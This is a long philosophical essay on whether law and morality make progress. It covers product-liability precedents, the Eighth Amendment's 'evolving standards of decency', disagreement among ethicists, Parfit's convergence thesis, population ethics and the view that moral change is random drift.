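*MacPherson v Buick* (1916) greatly widened the category of dangerous things. Donald MacPherson was hurt when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and his car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm without inspecting it properly, and had sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that a thing counts as dangerous if it is reasonably certain to put people in peril when carelessly made. If the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without checking it again, the maker owes them care, regardless of any contract. This definition covers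 almost anything that can hurt someone, so little was left of the rule in *Winterbottom*.

Britain followed in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought her in a café in Paisley. She said that the remains of a snail floated out of the bottle, but no court established whether this was true because the case was later settled. Three years earlier, Scottish judges had rejected similar claims about mice. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that Donoghue had a case against the manufacturer. Lord Atkin stated a general principle that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone so closely affected by their actions that they ought to have that person in mind.

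### Whether judges found the rule or made it

Cardozo wrote as though he had found the rule. He said the principle about danger had not changed since the days of stagecoaches, though the things it applied to had. A good argument supports him. New York's judges had protected Mrs Thomas because anyone could foresee that a careless label would hurt whoever took the medicine. That reason applies to a rotten wheel as well as it does to poison. Judges who accepted the ruling about belladonna already had a reason to rule for MacPherson, whether or not they had noticed it. Michele Moody-Adams could call this a deeper grasp of an old idea.

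But a federal court in New York had ruled for Cadillac in 1915 in a very similar case about a broken wheel. It had read much the same precedents as Cardozo, and it changed its mind in 1919, after his decision. In Solum's terms, the law seems to have been underdeterminate, and either ruling would have been respectable. British judges reached the same answer as Cardozo, but this doesn't prove much, because Lord Atkin cited him with approval. The two courts were therefore not independent in the way that Perrin's methods of counting molecules were.

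Some of the change corrected a factual mistake. The judges of 1842 expected ruinous lawsuits if they let people outside a contract sue. American carmakers nearly tripled their yearly output between 1916 and 1929, so Cardozo's ruling evidently didn't ruin them. Some of the change responded to new conditions, since by 1916 manufacturers sold most goods through dealers to people they would never meet. But the driver of a mail coach was always the person most likely to be hurt if it broke, and the judges in *Winterbottom* could have seen that in 1842.

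Later changes look more like decisions. Under Cardozo's rule, a manufacturer pays only if it was careless. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California made the maker of a power tool liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, mainly because manufacturers can bear the cost of injuries better than the people they injure. The judges chose who should pay for accidents that care may not prevent; they had not discovered that careful manufacturers were wronging their customers. Other sensible people have chosen differently.

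Kraus argues in *Legal Determinacy and Moral Justification* that moral reasons justify an area of law only if they fully determine how its cases should be decided. That requirement seems too strict. Lord Atkin's principle doesn't determine whether careful manufacturers should pay, but it gives a strong reason to reject the result in *Winterbottom*. We can therefore say that judges learned that manufacturers owe care to the people who use their products, and that they chose how far liability should extend beyond carelessness.

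### Counting states

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court considered the case of a soldier who had lost his citizenship for a desertion of less than a day during the Second World War. Chief Justice Earl Warren called this punishment cruel and wrote that judges must interpret the amendment according to the "evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". Warren took moral progress for granted and expected judges to keep up with it, which they have done largely by counting state laws.

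In 1989 the US Supreme Court allowed states to execute people for crimes they had committed at 16 or 17. Of the 37 states with the death penalty, 22 permitted it for 16-year-olds and 25 for 17-year-olds, so the Court found no national consensus against the practice. On the same day it allowed the execution of people with intellectual disability. Only two states with the death penalty had banned this, and the Court held that these two and the 14 states without the death penalty were too few to show a national consensus.

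In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court reversed its ruling on executing people with intellectual disabilities. The number of states with bans had risen from two to 18 since 1989, and no state had repealed one. The Court said that the number mattered less than "the consistency of the direction of change". In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it reversed its ruling on juveniles by five votes to four. By then, 30 states ruled out executing juveniles, 12 because they had no death penalty and 18 because they exempted anyone under 18. According to The New York Times, this was only five more than 16 years earlier. The Court conceded that change had been slower than in *Atkins*, but explained that people had recognised sooner that executing juveniles was wrong. The test for a consensus isn't very demanding if rapid change and slow change both count as evidence of one.

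The dissenting justices disputed which states should count. In both cases, Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that 18 was fewer than half of the 38 states that had the death penalty. In *Roper* he compared consulting the other 12 states to polling the Amish about electric cars. The same laws thus amount to a majority of 60% if one counts all 50 states, or a minority of 47% if one counts only those with the death penalty.

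The dissenters also questioned what a count could prove. In *Atkins*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought public opinion was the wrong measure of a constitutional rule, although he was willing to consider what legislatures had enacted. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Featured Supreme Court Opinions*, Scalia complained that the majority had replaced the people's judgement with its own. Their objections point to a real problem, because a count of laws measures what legislators think, and executing children would be no less cruel if thirty states had voted for it.

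The majority could answer that it never relied on counting alone. In *Roper*, the Supreme Court also argued that teenagers are more impulsive than adults, less able to escape bad surroundings, and still forming their characters, so even a terrible crime is weaker evidence that they are beyond reform. In *Atkins*, it argued that people with intellectual disability are less to blame and more likely to confess to crimes they did not commit. These are moral arguments with factual premises that researchers can check. The principle behind them, that punishment should be in proportion to the offence, was already in the Court's decisions in 1910. The improvement was mostly in the justices' understanding of the people they were applying it to.

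But if those arguments are good, it isn't obvious why the Court needed to count states. Lazarus (2005), in *The Supreme Court Strikes Down the Death Penalty For Juvenile Offenders*, thought *Roper* reached a morally good result by unconvincing legal reasoning. A defender could reply that the amendment forbids punishments that are cruel *and unusual*. State laws are good evidence of whether a punishment is unusual, even though they can't settle whether it is cruel.

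The Court also had to draw a line at some age, though nobody supposes that a murderer becomes fully responsible on a particular birthday. It admitted that any fixed age is open to objection, and chose 18 because society treats people as adults from that age for many other purposes.

### When the count turns round

State laws can also change in the other direction. In 2008 the Court held, in *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, that states may not execute people for raping a child if the child survives. Rogers (2026), in *Supreme Court protected child rapists from execution. Two states said no*, describes laws that Florida passed in 2023 and Tennessee passed in 2024 as designed to make the Court reconsider. Vega (2026), in *Judge tests ‘evolving standards of decency’ doctrine*, reported in September 2026 that a Missouri judge had argued that evolving standards may now permit such executions. Anyone who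 thinks a count of states measures decency has to accept that enough new laws of this kind would make the executions decent. Warren's phrase assumes that a society's standards improve as it matures.

The Court has largely stopped using the phrase. Vladeck (2026), in *257. Public Executions and the Eighth Amendment*, says that since 2019 the Court has moved towards asking which punishments were acceptable in 1791, when the amendment was adopted. He discusses a plan by the US defence secretary to broadcast the execution of Nidal Hasan, who carried out the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood. Vladeck thinks the fact that Americans gave up public executions long ago would have mattered a great deal under the older approach, and would matter much less now.

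*Atkins* still stands, though in December 2025 the law professor Jordan Steiker described the approach behind it as "hanging by a thread". The ruling left the states to decide who counts as intellectually disabled, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains. Alabama requires, among other things, an IQ of 70 or below. Joseph Smith, who murdered a man there in 1997, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. Because the tests are imprecise, his 72 could mean an IQ as low as 69. A federal court called this a close case, looked at how Smith coped with everyday life, and ruled that Alabama could not execute him.

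In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should weigh several IQ scores together, but it dismissed the appeal in May without an answer, with four justices dissenting. If Smith has a true IQ that the tests can only estimate, that part of the problem is uncertainty, which better tests would reduce. But even if his exact IQ were known, it could still be indeterminate whether a man with that score and his particular difficulties is intellectually disabled, though Alabama must either execute him or not.

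One of the dissenters, Justice Clarence Thomas, would overrule *Atkins* because he argues that the amendment originally banned cruel *methods* of punishment, such as disembowelling people alive, and does not limit whom a state may execute. The Court has not gone that far, but its recent decisions have been mixed. In the same month, according to Davis Vanguard's *Supreme Court Issues Key Decisions on Jury Discrimination and Intellectual Disability Claims* (2026), it let Texas execute Edward Busby despite expert findings that he was intellectually disabled. In June it left in place an order that stopped Alabama from executing Jeffery Lee with nitrogen gas. UPR (2026) reported that an appeals court had found the gas posed a substantial risk of severe pain, and that Lee had proposed a firing squad instead.

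### Whether "cruel" names something judges can study

Suppose a parliament in 1850 bans toxic wallpaper, though its members believe that green wallpaper coloured with arsenic is harmless. Chemists later show that it is poisonous. A judge who then applies the ban to this wallpaper has not changed the law, because parliament banned all toxic wallpaper, including kinds its members thought were harmless.

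The American philosophers Michael Moore (1985) and David Brink (1988) argued that moral words in the law can work the same way. On their view, "cruel" refers to whatever really is cruel, and people can form better theories of cruelty over time. In 1790 the first Congress let courts punish theft with up to 39 lashes. Its members may have understood the word "cruel" and still been wrong about flogging. If so, the justices in *Atkins* and *Roper* may have corrected a mistake about cruelty, as chemists corrected a mistake about arsenic.

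This gives Moore a reply to Thomas, who relies partly on an early dictionary that connects cruelty with savage punishments that cause pain. Moore can accept the definition and ask whether it is savage to execute a man who had "the mental age of a child", as two dissenting judges in Virginia put it. But the reply works only if cruelty is enough like toxicity that people can disagree about it and still be studying the same thing. Moral Twin Earth raised the same doubt about "right". Moore's reply also leaves out "unusual", which doesn't look like a moral word.

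The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in 1992 that it makes little practical difference whether Moore is right about moral truth. Judges who disagree about wallpaper can send a sample to a laboratory, but they have no agreed method for settling disagreements about cruelty. Each relies on her own convictions, so the result for the prisoner still depends on which judge hears the case. A realist who thinks her convictions are true is in no better position than a colleague who thinks the same of the opposite convictions.

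The history of the juvenile death penalty supports Waldron. The Court upheld it 5–4 in 1989 and struck it down 5–4 in 2005, with Justice Anthony Kennedy in the majority both times. Vladeck dates the latest shift to Kennedy's retirement in 2018. By contrast, Wilhelm Ostwald accepted molecules because separate measurements agreed, and his change of mind did not depend on appointing new chemists.

Moore's best reply is that a judge who believes there is a truth about cruelty has a reason to keep looking for her own mistakes. She does, but judges who reject moral realism can also worry about ignorance and prejudice, as Simon Blackburn does. Waldron's argument is limited too, because judges share methods for part of their work. They can find out how often people with intellectual disability make false confessions, and nearly all agree that punishment should bear some relation to blame. Waldron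 is most persuasive about the last step, when judges accept the same facts but still disagree about whether the death penalty is too harsh. He would leave that step to elected legislatures. Legislators have no better method of finding the answer, but he thinks voting at least gives each citizen's opinion equal weight.

### What precedent settles

Courts can end a dispute even when they can't resolve the moral disagreement behind it. A lower court must follow the decisions of a higher one, and a court usually follows its own past decisions even if it would now decide differently. From 1898 to 1966, the House of Lords treated itself as bound by its past decisions even when they were mistaken. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle a rule than to settle it right. This makes sense for many rules. Manufacturers can buy insurance once they know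 when they will have to pay, just as Swedish drivers were safer once everyone knew which side to use.

Judges and scientists both rely on earlier results, but only judges have a reason to keep following a mistaken one when other people have made plans around it. Thomas argues that the Court should overrule *Atkins* because it is badly wrong, because courts can't apply it consistently, and because nobody has legitimately relied on it. Only the first of these reasons concerns whether the decision was correct.

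Precedent can still help people reason. Cardozo could compare the cases about the poison, the scaffold and the coffee urn because earlier judges had recorded their decisions and reasons. But precedent also preserves errors. The Supreme Court approved racial segregation in 1896 and did not reject it in public schools until 1954. In the meantime, lawyers could cite the 1896 ruling as settled law.

Lawyers can also change their views about what is settled without any new discovery. In 1996 the legal scholar Mark Tushnet pointed out that determined advocates can turn an argument that most lawyers find silly into one that courts accept. Conservative campaigners did this for an individual right to own guns, as liberal campaigners did for same-sex marriage. Few people regard both changes as moral progress, and their becoming law doesn't show which of them was.

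Between 1990 and 2003, American states executed 19 people for crimes they had committed as juveniles, and the 1989 ruling allowed all of these executions. The Court may have been right by its own test in both 1989 and 2005, since state laws had changed in between. But if executing someone for what he did at 17 is cruel, those 19 executions were cruel too, and the 1989 ruling was wrong.

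## Whether moral philosophy has advanced

Moral philosophers, unlike judges, never have to reach a verdict, and no higher court can order them to treat a question as closed. That may be partly why they still argue about questions that Socrates asked. The British philosopher Derek Parfit had a more hopeful explanation. He thought non-religious moral philosophy had hardly begun.

*Non-Religious Ethics?* (Rosen, 2013) quotes the last paragraph of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit wrote that belief in God "prevented the free development of moral reasoning". He granted that a few earlier thinkers, such as David Hume, had worked on non-religious ethics, but he thought many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960. Nobody could yet predict whether moral philosophers would agree, as mathematicians do, so he thought it was not irrational to hope that they would.

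In *Is “Secular Moral Theory” Really Relatively Young?*, Leiter finds this implausible. Introductory ethics courses may well begin with Aristotle, but no introductory physics course does. Even counting only from the eighteenth century, secular ethics is about 250 years old. Biology without a creator is only about 150 years old, and biologists have made far more progress.

Some of Leiter's readers defended Parfit by pointing out that gods feature heavily in Aristotle's ethics and that he thought the best human life was the one most like theirs. Another reader replied that genome sequencing is much younger than ethics by any count and has progressed easily, so youth can't be the whole explanation. The best defence came from a reader who thought Parfit's hopes rested on a new method. Since John Rawls, moral philosophers have tested principles against detailed cases, tolerated more complicated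 theories, and stopped waiting for someone to settle whether there are moral facts. That explains Parfit's date of 1960, but it also means the method has had more than sixty years to produce results.

Rosen doubts that religion was ever the obstacle. Mainstream Western Christianity taught that people can recognise by reason the good that God commands, so Catholic thinkers felt free to borrow heavily from Aristotle. Atheists also disagree with one another about justice and equality. Rosen is wary of treating agreement as a sign of progress, because people in the ancient world agreed about as widely that slavery was justifiable as people now agree that it is wrong.

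### What ethicists agree about

Ethicists may agree more than their reputation suggests, which matters because too much disagreement could leave them without knowledge. Suppose ten friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out a restaurant bill. If they split five against five, none of them should be sure, but if nine agree, they can reasonably think the tenth made a mistake. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that ethicists don't know the answers to controversial moral questions, because other people who are no more likely to be mistaken reject those answers. Her argument is much stronger if ethicists are evenly split than if nine in ten agree.

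A philosopher ran two surveys on this question. The first, from about 2022, recruited 409 people through popular philosophy websites, and the results cover the 364 who had a doctorate or master's degree in philosophy. About nine in ten of those worked in ethics or claimed competence in it. For the second, the philosopher invited 136 ethicists at 28 randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

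In the first survey, support for the main moral theories was almost evenly divided. In the second, virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person would be like, had the most support, at about 42%. But on most of the roughly 100 practical questions, a clear majority gave the same answer. Among specialists in punishment, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. Leaving out people who were unsure, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy and 82.5% in the next three, but only 51% in the last three. Everyone in the second survey condemned slavery, and over 97% condemned foot-binding. *Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research*, based on a survey of 824 American bioethicists, also reports some areas of consensus.

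The people who answered may not be typical. Anyone who saw the first survey online could take part, and nearly two thirds of the ethicists invited to the second did not take part. Liberal respondents also outnumbered conservative ones by about ten to one. Perhaps ethicists agree about guns and abortion for the same reason that other liberals do, and their philosophy has little to do with it.

The surveys' author replies that if ethicists merely followed one another, they would presumably agree about moral theory too. Conservative ethicists also often side with the majority. In the first survey, 55% of them thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and in the second, 75% did.

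This second point is weaker than it looks. Only 10% of the conservatives in the first survey called themselves pro-choice, and none in the second did, so political views predict views on abortion quite well. The surveys also included very few conservatives. Nearly all their percentages in the second survey are multiples of 25, which suggests that there were about four of them. Only 11% of conservatives in the first survey wanted early abortion to be legal, against 75% in the second, but in groups this small one or two people can change the result completely.

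Even if the agreement is real, two surveys taken at about the same time can't show that ethicists have moved towards it. The PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 allow a rough comparison. In 2009 the most popular answer had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions, and Dellsén and colleagues think the 2020 figures still support the worry about disagreement. Support for moral realism did rise, from about 56% to 62%. Carini emphasizes the later figure in *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, but the 2020 survey reached a wider group of philosophers, which may explain part of the rise. No moral theory had majority support in either year.

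Over a longer period, moral theorists seem to have come to disagree more. Allan Gibbard recalls in *On What Matters*, his review of Parfit for the London Review of Books, that in the 1960s many leading moral philosophers accepted utilitarianism or something close to it. This change could be progress if later philosophers saw faults in utilitarianism that their teachers had missed, but it isn't the growing agreement that Parfit hoped for.

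### Different sides of one mountain

Parfit worried a great deal about this disagreement. He thought that if people who are as likely to be right as we are hold conflicting views, we may have reason to doubt that any of us could be right. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of three rival theories agree. His Kantian says that people ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. His rule consequentialist says that they ought to follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. His contractualist, following the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, says that they ought to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

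Parfit tries to show that these theories agree by asking which principles each person could rationally choose for everyone. He thinks each person has a strong impartial reason to choose the principles that would make things go best. Some people, such as slaveholders, also have personal reasons to prefer other principles, but Parfit thinks these never decisively outweigh the impartial ones. So everyone could rationally choose the principles with the best results. He argues that this is true of no other principles, so the Kantian and the rule consequentialist should follow the same ones. And if there is no alternative that everyone could rationally choose, nobody can reasonably reject them. Parfit concluded that people who defend the three theories "are climbing the mountain on different sides".

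A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reads Parfit's *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* as one long argument that moral progress is possible, but does not think it removes the disagreement. Parfit relies on views about reasons that many Kantians reject. At most, he has shown that a principle he thinks Kantians should hold, but don't, leads to the same conclusions as rule consequentialism. Rosen questions whether the principle is Kant's. In one passage, Kant seems to say that a lying promise is wrong because its victim can't agree *to* it. Rosen thinks this is a mistranslation and that Kant's verb means agreeing *with* someone, as two watches agree, rather than consenting.

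Many consequentialists would also reject Parfit's claim that they are climbing the same mountain as other moral theorists, because his version of consequentialism is about rules. According to Crisp (2020), in *Are We climbing the same mountain?*, most consequentialists judge each act by its results and have never much favored rule consequentialism. Suppose telling one lie would do slightly more good than harm, but a general rule against lying does more good than a rule that allows such lies. Someone who judges acts one by one will tell the lie, even though rule consequentialism forbids it.

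*Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) argues that even if all three theories agreed about every case, they would still disagree about *why* acts are right or wrong. A rule consequentialist may say that hanging an innocent man is wrong because a rule allowing it would have bad results, while someone else may say that it is wrong because it is unjust to him. Crisp thinks that agreement at this level is impossible by definition, since a consequentialist who came to think that the injustice was what ultimately mattered would no longer be one.

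Baumann compares this to rival scientific theories that fit all the same evidence, which philosophers have often used to argue against scientific realism. If the moral theories agreed about every possible act, no new case could ever favour one over another. By contrast, Perrin's measurements could help decide between Wilhelm Ostwald and the atomists, because only one side could explain them. A realist can still insist that one of the moral explanations is true, but people would have no obvious way to find out which. This is a problem for Parfit, who wanted to show that people can find the moral truth.

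How much this matters depends on what moral philosophers are supposed to provide. If they only need to know which acts are wrong, agreement on every verdict would be a great success. But if progress consists in understanding, as on Dellsén's account, such agreement would leave out much of what they were looking for.

### The distance between theories

Folke Tersman leads a project at Uppsala University, *Hidden Convergence in Ethics*, that is testing a more modest version of Parfit's idea. The hypothesis is that the main moral traditions are becoming more alike as their defenders improve them, although each still has capable supporters and the dispute between them seems to be making no progress. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, funds the project.

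To test the hypothesis, the researchers need a way to measure how far apart two moral theories are. Graham Oddie, who helped repair Popper's idea of closeness to the truth, has been working on this with Tersman and Olle Risberg. According to Umeå University's *Talk from the metaethics workshop* (2025), he has presented a concept of distance between ethical theories and three related notions of convergence. He considers this work preliminary, since a clear notion of convergence would show only that progress in ethics is possible.

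It is hard to measure whether moral theories have moved closer together. Suppose two theories once disagreed about 30 cases out of 100, and their modern descendants disagree about ten. On a simple count, they have moved closer. But if 50 of the cases are small variations on the same puzzle about a runaway tram, the count mostly measures their agreement about that puzzle. It also gives a distance of zero to theories that agree about every case for different reasons, a kind of disagreement Baumann thinks Parfit overlooked. And two theories can move closer to each other without moving closer to the truth.

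*Looking Back and Ahead* suggests that decades of objections have made moral theories more alike. When critics objected that consequentialists would have to hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, for instance, some consequentialists changed their account of which results are good, so that the theory no longer recommended the hanging. A Kantian whose principle forbids lying to a murderer can make a similar revision. After enough revisions, the theories give the same verdicts because their defenders have fitted them to the same judgements.

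It is then unclear why agreement between moral theories should reassure anyone. Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory*, find this harder to explain than most people would expect, even assuming that moral knowledge is possible. One simple explanation uses probabilities. Someone who gives each of three incompatible theories a 30% chance of being true can be at least 90% confident that an act is wrong if all three condemn it, without knowing which theory to believe. But if philosophers revised all three until they condemned the act, she learns little from their agreement that she couldn't have learned from the original judgement that the act was wrong. Perrin's methods of counting molecules, by contrast, were convincing because nobody had adjusted them to agree.

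This also weakens the first reply that the surveys' author gives, about independence. Ethicists with different theories may reach the same view of capital punishment through different arguments, but some may have known beforehand which conclusion they wanted to reach.

### Progress without agreement

Perhaps a discipline can advance without this agreement. Dellsén and colleagues distinguish two arguments that it can't, and reject the assumptions about progress behind both. The first, like McGrath's, is that experts who learn that their equals disagree lose their justification, and so their knowledge. The second is that a divided discipline has no collective answer.

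Disagreement can grow even as a field advances, as it did in geology. In 1910 most geologists agreed that the continents stay where they are. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that they drift, and geologists argued about it for half a century, although a much better theory was now available. Disagreement is common even in sciences that are doing well. Astrophysicists, when asked, report "some" disagreement about cosmic rays. Old agreements are also easy to forget. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar argues that philosophers have answered many of their earlier questions, but that nobody notices because new questions now go by the same names.

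*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) accepts that a research community can answer big questions while its members disagree, but adds that any given member is probably wrong. If ethicists are split equally among three incompatible theories, at least two thirds of them must be wrong about moral theory. Those who are wrong may find some comfort in the fact that their criticism helped those who are right.

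This is little evidence that moral *knowledge* has grown. We can call Wegener's proposal progress because surveys of the sea floor later supported it and most geologists came to accept it. If one of today's moral theories is true but nobody can tell which, moral philosophers have offered a good guess without yet knowing that it is right. Dellsén and colleagues would agree that disagreement makes progress hard to recognise. Results that all sides accept would help, and one branch of ethics has several.

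### How many people there should be

Population ethics goes back to Henry Sidgwick, who noticed in 1874 that utilitarians have to choose between maximizing total happiness and maximizing average happiness, because a larger population could have a higher total but a lower average. It became a field of its own largely through *Reasons and Persons*. Kitcher, in *The Lure of the Peak*, considers the part on population ethics the book's crowning achievement, but says that thoughtful readers of recent ethical theory may suspect it has become an academic game.

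Parfit found that the total view leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. On this view, for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. This follows because enough small amounts of happiness always add up to more than one large amount.

One can reach the same conclusion without the total view, so rejecting that view, the obvious response, is not enough to avoid it. Suppose we can measure how well a life goes, with 0 for a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, 3 for one only just worth living, and 100 for an excellent one.

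| World | People and how well their lives go | Total (billions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 1 billion at 101 and 99 billion at 1 | 200 | 2 |
| Z | 100 billion at 3 | 300 | 3 |

Everyone in A is slightly better off in A+, which also includes additional people who are just barely glad to be alive. Nobody has been harmed, so A+ seems better than A. Z has the same number of people as A+, but they are equally well off, and both total and average well-being are higher. So Z seems better than A+. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion.

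Someone who wants to avoid it might deny that A+ is better than A. The average view implies that A+ is worse, since the average falls from 100 to 2. But suppose a world has 100 people at 100. Adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to 50.5, while adding one person in agony at −50 lowers it only to about 98.5. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person in agony than the 100 people whose lives are worth living.

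On a different theory, a new life is a gain only if it goes better than some level, say 20. This also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because 100 billion lives at 3 count as an enormous loss. But adding 100 people at 19 is a loss of 100, while adding one person at −50 is a loss of only 70. So on this theory, too, it can be better to add the person in agony than the 100 others.

In 2000 the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that the same problem arises for every theory that ranks populations by how well people's lives go and meets three modest conditions. The first is that if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better. The second is, roughly, that if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still. The third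 is that a large enough number of excellent lives can make up for one bad life, when the alternative is the same number of lives barely worth living.

Any theory that meets these conditions implies the repugnant conclusion or one of two others. The "sadistic conclusion" is that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people whose lives are worth living. The "anti-egalitarian conclusion" is that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average well-being. Arrhenius has since proved similar results from weaker conditions.

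Nobody knew Arrhenius's result in 1950, and nobody in the field now seriously disputes his proof, so philosophers have certainly learned something. It is less obvious that they have learned anything moral, because an error theorist, who thinks that no population is better than any other, can accept every line of the proof. Justin Clarke-Doane, replying to Leiter, distinguishes agreement about what follows from what, which mathematicians have plenty of, from agreement about what is true. He thinks ethicists could reach the first kind by writing out their theories in a formal language, but that it would be a matter of logic and not very interesting.

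Clarke-Doane is right that the theorem by itself is not moral knowledge, but it can help people gain some. Someone who knows that equality with a higher average is better, and that the other conditions hold, can use it to infer that she must accept either the repugnant conclusion or the sadistic one. If she is also sure that the sadistic conclusion is false, she has learned that the repugnant conclusion is true. Most people had never thought that these principles conflict, and learning that they do improves their understanding, much as Ruth understood promises better after she noticed the injured cyclist.

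Some philosophers, such as Michael Huemer, have drawn the inference and accept the repugnant conclusion. In 2021, a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued in the journal *Utilitas* that a theory can imply it and still be adequate. In 1984, that implication had looked to many people like a refutation. Others start from the same theorem but are surest that Z is worse than A, so they give up one of the conditions. Kieran Setiya thinks that the field needs new concepts. After Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the foundations of mathematics in 1901, mathematicians settled on new foundations within a few decades. Population ethicists, by contrast, have known about their problem for over forty years without agreeing on which principle to drop.

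There may be nothing for them to agree on. If "better" can be made exact in several admissible ways, and each violates a different one of the principles, then it is determinately true that at least one principle is false, although no particular principle is determinately false. Parfit allowed for something like this in *Reasons and Persons*, where he wrote that part of morality might be objective while other moral questions had no true answers. He later told a critic that it would be a tragedy if there were no single true morality.

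## Whether history can show moral progress

Derek Parfit put his hopes in future agreement among moral philosophers. Other people think the best evidence for moral progress lies in the past, because slavery, foot-binding and public torture were once ordinary and nearly everyone now condemns them. But this judges the past by today's opinions, and the present will always compare well by that standard. A Virginia planter who defended slavery in 1850 could have judged the past by his own opinions and concluded that morality had improved up to his time.

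In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky describes readers who thought it circular to call the acceptance of homosexuality progress, since that judges the past by today's standards. He answers that he counts a change as progress only if a person endorses it for good reasons, and he expects most readers to find that this one qualifies. He has little to say to anyone who isn't persuaded by the example. That is a reasonable place to stop, but his answer shows only that most of us believe in moral progress. It doesn't show whether history supports that belief.

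### Drift that looks like progress

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put the objection more precisely in *Is Morality Preference?*, a dialogue he returns to in *Whither Moral Progress?* One character, Obert, cites free speech, democracy and the end of slavery as moral progress. The other, Subhan, replies that if we measure progress only by how much the past differs from the present, a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction, will look like progress too.

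Suppose that a society has a single moral value, which moves up or down by one unit in each generation with equal probability. Call the steps s₁, s₂ and so on. After *n* generations the value has moved a distance

D = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

D² is the sum of the squares of all the steps plus the products of different steps. Each square is 1, so the squares add up to *n*. The products are −1 as often as +1, so on average they cancel out. The average of D² is therefore *n*, and a typical distance is √*n*.

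| Generations before today | Typical distance from today's values |
|---|---|
| 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

A historian who plots the distance between past values and her own will see her ancestors coming steadily closer to the truth as she understands it, even if their values were changing without any direction. A historian in any other century could draw the same curve with his own generation at the end. The path of a single value would be irregular, because it would sometimes cross today's position and then move away again. These fluctuations mostly average out across dozens of values, so the approach looks smoother.

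The argument also applies to the future. Sixteen generations from now, people will typically be four units away from us, and they would look as bad to us as our ancestors do. Yudkowsky considers the reply that we don't think of ourselves as the summit of moral progress. He isn't sure of the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, so he can easily imagine a later civilisation that treats them as people and condemns ours for what it did to them. This shows that he doesn't define goodness as agreement with himself, but he admits it doesn't show that past changes were improvements.

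*Value evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that for most of history most people thought values were decaying. The Greeks told of a golden age followed by worse ones, and Hindus of four ages in decline. If drift always looks like progress, we might instead expect people in every age to have believed in progress. Perhaps people judge by the values they learned when they were young. A woman of seventy would then see progress up to her childhood and decline since. That fits random drift quite well, but it makes the random-walk argument better as a warning about how to read charts of the past than as an account of how people have felt about the past.

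### What would count against drift

*Value evolution* also claims that nobody could have empirical evidence that values have improved. But evidence could at least show that they haven't drifted at random. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a test. He imagines that a culture's morality consists of 26 values, each scored between −1 and +1. One culture might score +0.8 for racial equality, and another −0.3 because its members think people should favour their own race.

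Suppose the right score for some value is +0.8. If societies tend towards the moral truth, those near +0.8 should stay near it, and those at −0.6 should move towards it over the centuries, with some setbacks. If values drift, no score should be hard to leave, and trends should fade or run in both directions. Schwitzgebel thinks researchers could in principle check this by surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia, though it would be difficult to do well. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed the simpler test of listing moral judgements that changed long ago and counting how often they have flipped back since. The speed of change also helps distinguish drift from a steady trend. Over four times as many generations, drifting values typically move only twice as far, while values following a steady trend move four times as far.

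These tests could rule out drift, but a trend need not be towards the truth. Hassan mentions that people around the world increasingly wear the same brands of trainers. That trend might well pass Schwitzgebel's test, but people don't take it as evidence that one brand is correct.

Even random changes can produce a trend. *Narrowing circle*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's explanation of why evolution seems directed toward complexity. The first living things were about as simple as life can be. Their descendants could not become much simpler, so random changes could only make them more complex. Moral concern may have had a similar starting point. If early humans cared about almost nobody outside their own band, random changes could easily have widened their concern but could hardly have narrowed it.

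### One direction in many countries

Michael Huemer thinks that the actual pattern is too orderly to be explained by drift. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he replies to sceptics such as Sharon Street with what he calls an empirical case for realism. He relies on a trend away from violence and towards equality and respect for the dignity of individuals, which he calls liberal. The trend covers slavery, torture, aggressive war, colonial rule, democracy and votes for women. The changes fit together, and he thinks they have reached nearly every country. In a passage that Hassan quotes, he says the simplest explanation of why people abolished slavery is that "slavery was unjust".

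Huemer also explains why his less biased reformers took so long. According to *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, he thinks people find it hard to believe something radically at odds with their culture, but fairly easy to believe something slightly at odds with it. So each generation of reformers moves opinion only a short way, and the next starts from there.

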